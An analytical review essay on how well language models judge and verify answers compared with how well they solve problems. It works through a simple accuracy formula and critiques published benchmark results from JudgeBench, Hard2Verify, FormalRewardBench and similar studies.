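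accuracy = p + (1 − p)(1 − m)/2

With p = 0.6 and m = 0.2, the judge solves 60 of 100 problems. Of the 40 it fails, it matches the wrong candidate on 8 and guesses on 32. Half of these guesses are correct, which brings its accuracy to 76%. On much harder problems, with p = 0.1 and m = 0.4, it solves 10 of 100, matches the wrong candidate on 36 and guesses on 54, so its accuracy is 37%.

A judge can therefore score below chance by making the same mistakes as the model that wrote the wrong answer. This happens when m is greater than p/(1 − p). For example, a judge that solves a tenth of the problems falls below 50% if it shares the candidate's error on more than one in nine of the problems it fails. A judge that solves at least half of the problems never falls below 50%. Shared errors are likely when a model judges its own wrong answer, or when a problem leads most models to make the same mistake.

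The formula leaves out anything the judge learns from the candidates. A judge can reject an answer without solving the problem, as with the line equation that failed when x was 8. It may also solve a problem only after reading a good solution, or abandon its own correct answer after reading a persuasive wrong one.

Code has no final answer to compare, since two correct programs can use different algorithms and share almost no lines. A judge that has written a working program still has to find out whether each candidate handles every input, and without running the code it has to trace each one by hand. In the formula, accuracy can never be lower than p because solving the problem guarantees the right verdict, but that guarantee does not hold for code.

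### The solver test on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues also asked four chat models to solve the questions behind JudgeBench's pairs. The table compares each model's accuracy as a solver with its accuracy as a judge.

| Model | Mathematics, solved | Mathematics, judged | Coding, solved | Coding, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
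| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Tan and colleagues print Llama's solver scores as 63.27% in mathematics and 67.86% in other reasoning, but the two are almost certainly swapped. There are 56 mathematics problems, so 38 correct answers give 67.86%, and no whole number of correct answers gives 63.27%. With the corrected figure, which the table uses, Llama judges only one more mathematics problem correctly than it solves, a smaller lead than the printed score implies.

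All four models judged more pairs correctly than they solved problems in mathematics, and all four did the reverse in coding. In total, they solved 126 of 224 mathematics problems and judged 154 pairs correctly. In coding, they solved 123 of 168 problems and judged 84 pairs correctly.

Over all 350 questions, solving and judging look much closer. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. The four models also rank in the same order on both measures. Tan and colleagues conclude that judging is highly correlated with solving, but the comparison covers only four models. Similar percentages also do not mean similar ability, because a model that guesses solves almost no open questions but scores between 25% and 50% when judging between two answers under JudgeBench's rule.

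The invented judge fits GPT-4o's mathematics result if m is about 0.22, assuming that a guessing judge makes the same guess in both orders. If it guesses afresh for each order, its guesses are right in both only a quarter of the time. Even if they never matched a wrong candidate, GPT-4o could then score at most 69% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at most 53%. Both scored higher, so reading the candidates may have helped them. But with 56 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points, which is enough to account for both differences.

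In coding, all four models scored below their solver accuracy, which the formula does not allow. JudgeBench's rule on conflicting verdicts explains part of the shortfall. The most generous correction gives half credit for every pair a model got wrong, as if each were a conflict or a tie. That would raise GPT-4o to 79.8% and Llama to 75.0%, both above their solver accuracy. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reach 82.1%, 6 points below its solver accuracy, and Gemini would reach 63.1%, about a point below. Without the correction, Claude could write a working program for 37 of the 42 problems but could reliably recognise one for only 27.

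Gemini's 26.2% is about what coin flipping scores under that rule.

The comparison also uses only questions that GPT-4o sometimes fails, so its solver accuracy was bound to be middling. GPT-4o wrote the incorrect candidates, so m should be higher for it than for the other models. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how solving and judging ability are related on ordinary problems.

### Correlations across eleven judges

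Larger comparisons also find that better solvers are better judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of questions, then compared its own answer with one from each of seven other models, without being told who wrote which. The researchers scored only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

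The correlation between solver accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 on 500 competition mathematics problems, 0.71 on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 0.90 on Python exercises.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. If the rival model solves half the problems and the two models' errors are independent, a judge that always picks its own answer will have judging accuracy equal to its solving accuracy, without any judging skill. For example, if the judge solves 80 of 100 problems, only the judge is right on 40 and only the rival is right on 10, so the judge picks correctly on 40 of those 50, or 80%. A judge that solves 30 of 100 would score 30% in the same way.

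Real judges favoured their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it preferred its own on 86% of the mathematics problems and 73% of the knowledge questions. These rates are the closest measurements to the invented judge's m, for the extreme case where the wrong answer is the judge's own. Chen and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger in better solvers, at least on mathematics and knowledge questions.

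Good solvers are seldom in that position, however. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on mathematics and only one answer was right, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time. Together with the 86%, this implies that its own answer was the wrong one in only about 4% of the pairs that Chen and colleagues scored, so the 86% comes from fairly few problems. The researchers also found that judges that reasoned at length before the verdict were less likely to stick with their own mistakes, which is one way written reasoning could help a judge even when its first attempt fails.

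### Judging other models' mathematics

A cleaner test has each judge assess answers from many models, most of them not the judge itself. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used eight open models as both solvers and judges. Each judge assessed all 36 pairings of solvers, including each model paired with itself, in both orders. The problems were 1,319 from GSM8K, 254 multiple-choice algebra questions from AQUA-RAT, and 1,516 from the two hardest levels of MATH.

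The judge could choose among four verdicts: both answers are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is right. Random guessing scores 25%. The table shows solver accuracy beside judging accuracy on the pairs with exactly one right answer.

| Judge | GSM8K, solved | GSM8K, judged | MATH, solved | MATH, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 64.1% | 73.9% | 70.2% |
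| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 76.9% | 64.5% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.3% | 78.2% | 47.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.0% | 52.3% | 38.8% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.5% | 58.1% | 31.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 59.3% | 20.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.5% | 27.8% | 7.2% | 22.6% |

The weakest solver was also the weakest judge on both datasets, and the strongest solvers were mostly good judges, but there were large exceptions. Qwen 2.5 72B solved the most problems on all three datasets, but the 14B version scored 9 to 13 points higher as a judge. On MATH, Gemma 2 27B solved almost twice as many problems as Llama 3.1 8B but scored 19 points lower as a judge.

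Across the eight judges, these figures give a correlation between solving and judging of 0.87 on GSM8K, 0.86 on AQUA-RAT and 0.73 on MATH. Much of that comes from Gemma 2 2B, which is far below the others on both measures. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.57, 0.56 and 0.48. With only seven judges, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance. The data support the claim that a model which can hardly solve anything judges badly, but they are much weaker evidence on whether better solvers are better judges among reasonably capable models.

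When both answers were right, the best judges recognised it more than 95% of the time. They did worst when both were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B chose the correct verdict 95% of the time on GSM8K and 79% on MATH when the two candidates agreed on the final answer, but 70% and 49% when they disagreed.

### What the high R-squared measures

Stephan and colleagues report a much closer relationship using a different calculation. For each of four large judges, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the judge's accuracy from its own solving accuracy and that of each of the two candidate models. The R-squared was between 0.85 and 0.93, meaning that the regressions accounted for 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy.

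These regressions don't show that a judge's own solving ability determines how well it judges. Each regression covers one judge on 36 pairings on each of three datasets, or 108 combinations. The judge's solver accuracy takes only three values, one per dataset, so it mostly reflects how hard each dataset is. The candidates' accuracies vary across the pairings and can account for much more of the variation in judging performance.

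The outcome in the regression is also judging accuracy on all problems, including those that both candidates solved. If the candidates' errors were independent, a judge that always answered "both right" would be correct on about 81% of problems for two candidates that each solve 90%, and about 16% for two that each solve 40%. The candidates' solver accuracies would predict this judge's accuracy very well, although it never reads an answer. The real judges are less extreme, but "both right" made up 50 to 55% of their verdicts.

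Measuring how a judge's solving ability affects its judging requires comparing different judges on the same candidate answers, as in the correlations across the eight judges.

### The pull towards stronger models

When exactly one of two answers was right, judges did better if the right answer came from the better solver. Stephan and colleagues found that judging accuracy correlated strongly (r² above 0.78) with the gap in solving accuracy between the model that was right and the model that was wrong.

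Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge was highest, at 94.6% of 1,655 verdicts, when Qwen 2.5 14B was right on MATH and Gemma 2 2B was wrong. It was lowest, at 14.5% of 62 verdicts, when Gemma 2 2B was right and Llama 3.1 70B itself was wrong. When both answers came from the same model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the judge chose correctly 49.5% of the time.

Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and that judges respond to the writing. Shared errors could produce the same pattern. A problem that a very weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong is unusual, and probably contains a trap that other strong models, including the judge, also fall into. In the formula, p would then be low and m high, and with p = 0.1 and m = 0.8, accuracy is 19%, close to Llama's score. The weak model may also have reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice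 questions, and a judge that noticed the bad reasoning would reject the answer.

The pull towards stronger models also makes weak judges look better than they are. Right answers come mostly from the stronger model in a pair, so a judge that just favoured the more competent-looking solution would often be correct. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 20.7% of the MATH problems, chose correctly on 60.7% of the pairs with one right answer. The formula predicts no more than about 60%, even if the judge never shared an error with the wrong solution and guessed between only two options. It had four verdicts to choose from, so guessing would add less.

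To test how much style affects the judges' verdicts, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from the text of the two answers. Some classifiers used word frequencies, and others used only sequences of grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. The classifiers correctly predicted about 70 to 75% of the verdicts, and Stephan and colleagues infer that the judges decide largely independently of the reasoning.

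That inference goes too far. Always predicting "both right" would match 50 to 55% of verdicts, so the classifiers add about 15 to 26 points. Word frequencies also indicate a problem's topic, and therefore its likely difficulty, and may indicate whether the two solutions share numbers. Even a judge that reasoned well would say "both right" more often on easy topics, and the classifier would learn to predict that.

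Stephan and colleagues also found that judges were useful for ranking models but added very little when choosing individual answers. The large judges consistently picked more answers from the better solver in a pairing, and the small ones did so in over 90% of pairings. The judges' tendency to favour stronger models helps with this ranking. When choosing individual answers, Llama 3.1 70B was on average 0.3 points more accurate than the better candidate model alone, and Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.9 points more accurate. The other two large judges brought no average gain.

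A simpler method did at least as well for all four. The judge model solves the problem itself, and a program takes the majority answer among the judge and the two candidates. When the candidates disagree and the judge's answer matches one of them, the vote selects that one, which is the invented judge's matching rule. The judges saw both full solutions but chose no better on average, so on these problems, at least for models of 2024 that wrote short analyses, reading the candidates added nothing beyond what the judge could have contributed by solving the problem.

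### Whether checking is easier than solving

Many people expect checking to be easier than solving, and some evidence from difficult mathematics supports them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct.

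Pandit and colleagues then asked each of the three models to mark the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the model's marks matched the experts' on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the model whose work it checks.

The comparison favours the verifier because the experts also marked as wrong any step that depended on an earlier mistake. The solver loses credit for all of those steps, while a verifier that notices the mistake late can still get credit for several of them. Suppose a ten-step proof first goes wrong at step 4. The solver gets credit for 3 steps. A verifier that overlooks the mistake until step 6, and rejects everything from there, agrees with the experts on 8. A higher share for the verifier does still show that the models caught some errors, since a model that marked every step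 correct would agree with the experts only on the steps the solver got right.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than half its steps correctly, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers and found that the weaker ones accepted nearly every step, so their true positive rates approached 100% while their true negative rates fell towards zero. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on individual steps was 86.5%, while GPT-4.1 reached 56.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The ranking roughly follows how well the models solve very hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs a minimum level of solving ability. Checking may therefore be easier than solving for a model near the level of the problem, but no easier for one well below it.

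More reasoning helped here too. When the effort setting went from low to high, the step-level score (the harmonic mean of the two rates) rose from 59.7 to 70.9 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller model made almost no difference, as with the small Qwen3 judges. As before, part of the gain from higher effort could come from better solving.

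### Models that can produce answers they cannot judge

However, producing a solution can be easier for language models than analysing one, whereas people often find analysis easier. Stephan and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by West and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, that call this the generative AI paradox. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding results on JudgeBench fit this description.

Formal proofs are a more extreme case. In the programming language Lean 4, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and a program called a type checker accepts it only if every step is valid. Developers have trained specialised models to write such proofs. The checker gives no credit for a nearly complete proof, so developers would also like a reward model that can give partial credit. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) compared how well specialised provers, general models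 and models trained as judges could tell 250 valid proofs from invalid ones.

The correct proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a strong open prover. Claude Opus 4.5 prepared the incorrect versions by five methods, with 50 pairs for each:

- changing one small detail, such as swapping two hypotheses
- adding comments that justify a faulty proof
- replacing the proof with Python code
- making a mistake typical of language models
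- writing a long, elaborate proof that fails

Trained judges scored higher on average than theorem provers in Ulusan and colleagues' results, but by less than their introduction suggests. The introduction gives 52.8% for the judges and 12.8% for the provers. The 52.8% is the score of the best trained judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, when it rated each proof separately. The 12.8% matches none of the provers' scores in the results, and the best two provers reached 36.4% on the same test. On average, the eight trained judges scored 35% and the six provers 18%. When the models compared both proofs directly and had to give the same verdict in both orders, the averages were 34% and 8%.

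Much of the trained judges' lead over the provers comes from the Python pairs, which a model can judge just by noticing that one answer is in the wrong language. Most trained judges got 80 to 100% of these right, against 46% for Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, the best prover on the benchmark. On the four methods that used only Lean, that prover averaged 19% in direct comparisons, and the other provers mostly scored below 10%. Among the trained judges, CompassJudger-14B also averaged 19%, Skywork-Critic-70B averaged 12%, and Selene-70B, the strongest in direct comparison, averaged 32%. Coin flipping scores 25% under the same rule, so most trained judges could not reliably tell valid Lean proofs from invalid ones either.

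Very low scores may also reflect a failure to give usable verdicts. Ulusan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a general model trained on mathematics, was never right and gave the same verdict in both orders of the two proofs 98.4% of the time. The model probably rarely gave a readable verdict. Ulusan and colleagues conclude instead that it consistently chose the wrong proof, but that would require telling valid proofs from invalid ones almost perfectly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had a different problem, which was that it usually chose whichever proof came first. It was right 94.9% of the time when the valid proof came first and 9.8% when it came second.

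Ulusan and colleagues offer three explanations for the provers' results. Provers train only on correct proofs, so they may never learn what a mistake looks like. Finding a flaw may require different abilities from constructing a proof. Trained judges may also pick up general evaluation habits from varied data. The position bias and the Python results also point to a simpler factor, that heavy training on writing proofs can leave a model unable to follow instructions for any other task.

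Proofs, like programs, have no final answer to match. Two valid proofs of a theorem may have nothing in common, so a prover that can prove the theorem still has to check each candidate line by line. The best judge overall was a general model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 70.1% when it scored proofs separately and 59.8% when it compared them directly. It had also written or altered the invalid proofs, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with its own work.

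## How judges do on problems they cannot solve

If a judge's accuracy depends on whether it can solve the problem, it should be least reliable on the problems where people most need its help. A stronger version of the idea holds that a judge does no better than chance on problems it can't solve. That version combines three conditions that don't always occur together: the problem is hard for models in general, the judge can't solve it, and the judge's verdicts on it are indistinguishable from guessing. A judge may solve a problem that most other models can't, and a judge that can't solve a problem may still detect that an answer contradicts itself.

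### Difficulty as an average pass rate

CodeJudgeBench labels a pair hard when strong judges get it wrong, so their low scores on hard pairs partly follow from the definition. Zhou and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how often models solved each problem. They had 15 models answer each problem 64 times. A model's pass rate is the share of its answers that match the key, and a problem's difficulty score is the average pass rate across the models, so a higher score means an easier problem.

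The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, from grade-school word problems to competition questions. They also included 1,196 multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects and 901 language-reasoning problems, mostly about what follows from a short text.

Each of the 15 models then acted as a verifier. For every problem, it judged eight answers from each solver, four right and four wrong where possible. It judged them one at a time, without the answer key, and wrote an explanation before each verdict. The Qwen3 models had thinking mode off in the main experiments.

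The score measures difficulty for this group of models, four of which have 4 billion parameters or fewer. A problem that three models always solve and the other twelve never solve has a score of 0.2, which counts as hard. The best judges can therefore often solve the study's hard problems, and current models would probably find many of them easy.

Computing the score requires an answer key, which a developer judging new problems doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues also tried an estimate without a key, based on how much a small model's answers vary. They sampled eight answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B and calculated

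difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8

where pⱼ is the share of the eight answers that gave result j. If five answers say 12, two say 15 and one says 9, the estimate is 0.43. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when all eight differ, so here a high value means a hard problem. The estimate fails when the small model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, because the problem then looks easy. The main results for difficulty nevertheless held when the researchers used it in place of the pass rate.

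### Where accuracy levels off

Across all the mathematics problems, better solvers were better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship depended on difficulty. On problems with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solver accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, with scores between 0.1 and 0.3, balanced accuracy improved a little among the weakest verifiers and then levelled off at about 65%, however well the verifier could solve such problems.

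A balanced accuracy of 65% is 15 points above guessing. The mathematics results therefore support the claim that judges do worse on problems that are hard for models in general, but not the claim that they guess.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a lack of ability. Even their best solvers succeeded on no more than about 60% of attempts at hard problems, so none had reached the level that reliable checking requires. The invented judge that matches candidates against its own answer can be used to test this explanation. As a verifier, it accepts only answers that agree with its own. Its true positive rate is p, its true negative rate is p + (1 − p)(1 − m), and its balanced accuracy follows the same formula as its accuracy on pairs, p + (1 − p)(1 − m)/2. The table compares this formula with Zhou and colleagues' approximate figures for individual verifiers, assuming that wrong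 answers never match (m = 0).

| Difficulty score | Verifier | Own solver accuracy | Balanced accuracy, measured | Balanced accuracy by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 (hard) | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | a weaker solver | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% | 90% |

Qwen2.5-72B did as well on hard problems as the matching rule allows, but Qwen3-32B fell short on both hard and medium problems. Shared errors could explain its shortfall on hard problems if its wrong answers matched the candidates' half the time. They can't explain the shortfall on medium problems, where it solved about 80% but reached a balanced accuracy of only 75%, because the formula never gives a result below the solve rate p. Qwen3-32B would probably have judged the medium-problem answers better by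 solving each problem and comparing the results. Part of the plateau may therefore occur because verifiers don't use their ability to solve the problems.

Solving ability is also a poor guide to judging accuracy on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, with scores above 0.9, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues think the difference comes from noticing subtle mistakes in another model's reasoning, which a model can fail to do even when it solves the problem easily.

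### Why judges reject right answers

Harder problems mainly make a verifier more likely to reject correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, the true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest for every model family in all three subjects. The true negative rate showed no clear trend.

One of their examples, a competition problem with a score of 0.075, shows how this happens. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob has six balls when he chooses, two of them the same colour, and he must pick one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A solver with 3 billion parameters got this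 right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, correctly counted six possible outcomes, two of them favourable. It then gave 1/5 as the correct answer and rejected the solution, on the grounds that only one specific ball out of the six would do, which would have made the probability 1/6.

To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group and had GPT-4.1-mini check whether GPT-4o's critique of each answer included a full or partial solution of its own, and whether that solution contained a mistake. On hard problems, 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected an answer contained such a mistake. The share was lower on easier problems.

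This is good evidence that faulty solving contributes to wrong rejections, but the size of the contribution is uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count any claim that contradicts the answer key as a mistake. A verifier that was already going to reject an answer for another reason might produce a false "correct" answer to support the rejection. The analysis would count that mistake too, even though it did not cause the rejection.

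The other 61% of wrong rejections need a different explanation. Some may be reasonable, because the labels depend only on the final result. On a hard problem, a weak solver is more likely to reach the right result by luck or through a bad argument, and if a verifier rejects the solution because of the argument, the rejection is still counted as wrong.

Verifiers also reject right answers on material that doesn't seem hard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes a test of the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM in which the wrong answers were deliberately corrupted versions of good ones. The model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. The review finds that most model-based verifiers instead accept too many wrong answers.

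### Below chance on multiple-choice problems

On hard language-reasoning problems, the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study had a balanced accuracy below 50%. In one example, the premises are that some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The task is to judge whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles, answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The correct answer is "Uncertain", because the premises don't rule out a mammal also being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B, as the verifier, relied on general knowledge to conclude that the answer should be "No", and rejected a correct "Uncertain". If it judged other responses the same way, it would also accept a wrong "No".

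The matching rule explains why this drives accuracy below chance. Suppose a verifier never solves any problem in a group, so p = 0. It then rejects every right answer, so its true positive rate is zero. It still rejects wrong answers that differ from its own. (Zhou and colleagues reverse this condition in their appendix, as if the two answers had to agree.) If there are k options and both models pick at random among the k − 1 wrong ones, their choices match with probability 1/(k − 1).

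| Answer format | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 options | 50% | 25% |
| 4 options | 67% | 33% |
| 10 options | 89% | 44% |
| Open answer, wrong answers never match | 100% | 50% |

The effect almost disappears when there are many possible answers, which fits the results. The language-reasoning set contains questions with three and four options, while the exam questions have ten and the mathematics answers are open. Zhou and colleagues did not find verifiers below chance on the exam or mathematics questions. They attribute the below-chance scores to this mechanism, though the verifiers evidently didn't follow the rule strictly.

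A verifier with 25% balanced accuracy is systematically wrong, since guessing would score 50%. Anyone who knew this could reverse its verdicts and reach 75%.

### Strong solvers' errors are harder to catch

The true negative rate depends much more on which model wrote the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. Nearly all the other verifiers showed the same decline. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the wrong answers from each solver came from the same problems. A verifier that accepts 83% of wrong answers can't have a balanced accuracy above 58.5%, even if it accepts every right one.

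Weak solvers make mistakes that are easy to spot. One problem asks how likely the sum is to be even when two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that the sum is odd when exactly one of them chooses 2. It then added the probability of that case to those of the even cases, 1/36 + 10/36 + 25/36, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution, and a reader can do the same without working out the correct answer, 13/18.

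Strong solvers tend to make errors such as overlooking a case early in the argument, then continuing with steps consistent with that error. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues again used GPT-4.1-mini to check about 99,000 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing final results. These flaws became less common as the solvers got stronger.

Answer keys contain some errors, which could also add to the decline. A strong solver makes fewer mistakes, so the key is probably wrong in a larger share of the cases where its answer is marked wrong. A verifier that accepts such an answer loses credit for a correct judgment. Zhou and colleagues used several checking programs and two language models to catch right answers that a program had marked wrong because of formatting, but this doesn't correct errors in the key.

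Both models in the pair with the 17% figure are also from the Qwen family, and related models may share mistakes. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a similar study of solvers and verifiers, found that verification is particularly effective when the two models come from different families. The formula implies this if models from different families match each other's wrong answers less often.

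### Thinking mode and a larger verifier

Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Like the other verifiers, these accepted more right answers on easier problems and had more trouble with strong solvers' errors than with weak solvers'. Unlike the others, they also rejected more wrong answers on easier problems.

A verifier that solves the problem and compares answers should behave this way, because both rates rise with p under the matching rule. The verifiers without thinking mode improved only at recognising right answers. Together with Qwen3-32B's poor results compared with the matching rule, this suggests that verifiers writing short critiques often follow the candidate's argument without solving the problem themselves, while a long trace leaves room to solve it.

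Size made less difference. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters and ran without thinking mode, showed the same two patterns on mathematics as the smaller verifiers. So did Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one telling it to solve the problem before judging and the other telling it to grade the solution step by step like a teacher.

These extra experiments test how difficulty and solver strength affect the two rates. They don't include the comparison of solving with judging on hard problems, so it is unknown whether thinking mode would raise the 65% plateau. Pandit and colleagues found that more reasoning effort helped the GPT-OSS verifiers on olympiad proofs, which is a reason to expect that it would.

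### Filtering a solver's answers

A verifier that makes many mistakes can still be useful as a filter. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check all 64 answers that a solver gave to a problem, kept the ones it accepted, and measured the share that were right. If GPT-4o rejected all 64, they used the solver's unfiltered pass rate. On 181 mathematics problems with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before filtering and 2.5 points more accurate after.

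The weaker solver gains more because its errors are easier to catch. If a solver is right with probability a, the share of right answers among those the verifier accepts is

a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR))

where TPR and TNR are the verifier's true positive and true negative rates. Take an invented weak solver that is right 60% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Filtering raises its accuracy to 77%. A stronger solver is right 70% of the time, but the verifier rejects only 40% of its wrong answers and accepts 95% of its right ones. Its accuracy rises to 79%, and a 10-point gap has shrunk to less than 2.

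The Gemma result is a favourable case. Over whole subjects, filtering closed 30 to 50% of the gap for most pairs of solvers and widened it for some. Solvers somewhat stronger than the weakest gained the most. They still made obvious errors but also produced enough right answers that the verifier recognised.

Filtering can also save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o alone 95.2%. Qwen3-4B's answers filtered by GPT-4o were right 95.4% of the time. GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to check an answer and 482 to write one.

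In the same experiments, GPT-4o gave clearly larger gains as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on problems of intermediate difficulty. The two gave similar gains on very easy problems, on the hardest problems and on answers from strong solvers, and in those cases neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. Both verifiers recognised nearly all the right answers to the very easy problems, and neither judged the hardest ones well.

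### Questions that the judge itself got wrong

A judge's average score on hard problems mixes problems it can solve with problems it can't. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *No Free Labels*. They asked each model a set of questions, had people grade its answers, and then measured how well the model judged answers to the questions it had got right and to those it had got wrong.

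Financial analysts wrote 160 of the 200 questions from scratch, with a worked answer to each, on business and finance topics such as how to account for leased telephones. The other 40 are mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test. Six models answered every question, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

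Five of the six models served as judges. Each wrote out its reasoning, and its verdict was the majority vote over five attempts. The judges assessed single answers and pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A pair counted as a tie if the judge chose a different answer when the order was swapped.

The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

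κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that guesses has a κ of about 0, and a perfect judge has a κ of 1. If the pairs are balanced and the judge never declares a tie, chance agreement is 50%, so judging 65% of pairs correctly gives κ = 0.30. In the table, "solved" questions are those the judge itself had answered correctly, and "unsolved" questions are those it had answered incorrectly.

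| Judge | Pairs, solved, no reference | Pairs, unsolved, no reference | Pairs, unsolved, human reference | Single, solved, no reference | Single, unsolved, no reference | Single, unsolved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
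| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

All five judges did worse in both formats on the questions they had got wrong, and most did much worse. Even allowing for margins of error of 0.05 to 0.14 on the unsolved questions without a reference, four of them still did better than chance in both formats, though GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B barely did so on single answers. Only Phi-4 was indistinguishable from chance. On pairs, GPT-4o and Llama still chose correctly about two-thirds of the time.

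The single-answer figures probably exaggerate the drop, because few answers to a question that a judge failed are likely to be right, and κ shrinks when one label is rare even if the judge is equally accurate. A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones has a κ of 0.40 when half the answers are right and 0.19 when one in ten is.

Judges' bias towards their own answers also widens the difference, as in Chen, Wei and colleagues' comparison. One of the six answers to each question came from the judge, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it.

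### What a reference answer restores

A human-written reference answer removed most of the difference. GPT-4o's κ for single answers to unsolved questions rose from 0.16 to 0.81, and even Phi-4 reached 0.75 on pairs. These judges evidently did poorly without a reference because they had no correct solution to compare the answer with. Over all the single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a κ of 0.63, while the larger GPT-4o had 0.47 without them.

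Giving a judge a reference it had written itself raised κ on pairs from solved questions, from 0.67 to 0.88 for Phi-4 and from 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. On unsolved questions, it lowered GPT-4o's κ from 0.30 to 0.16 and did not improve Phi-4's. This follows from the matching rule. Telling a judge to solve the problem first helps when its solution is right, but can make it more confident in an error when its solution is wrong.

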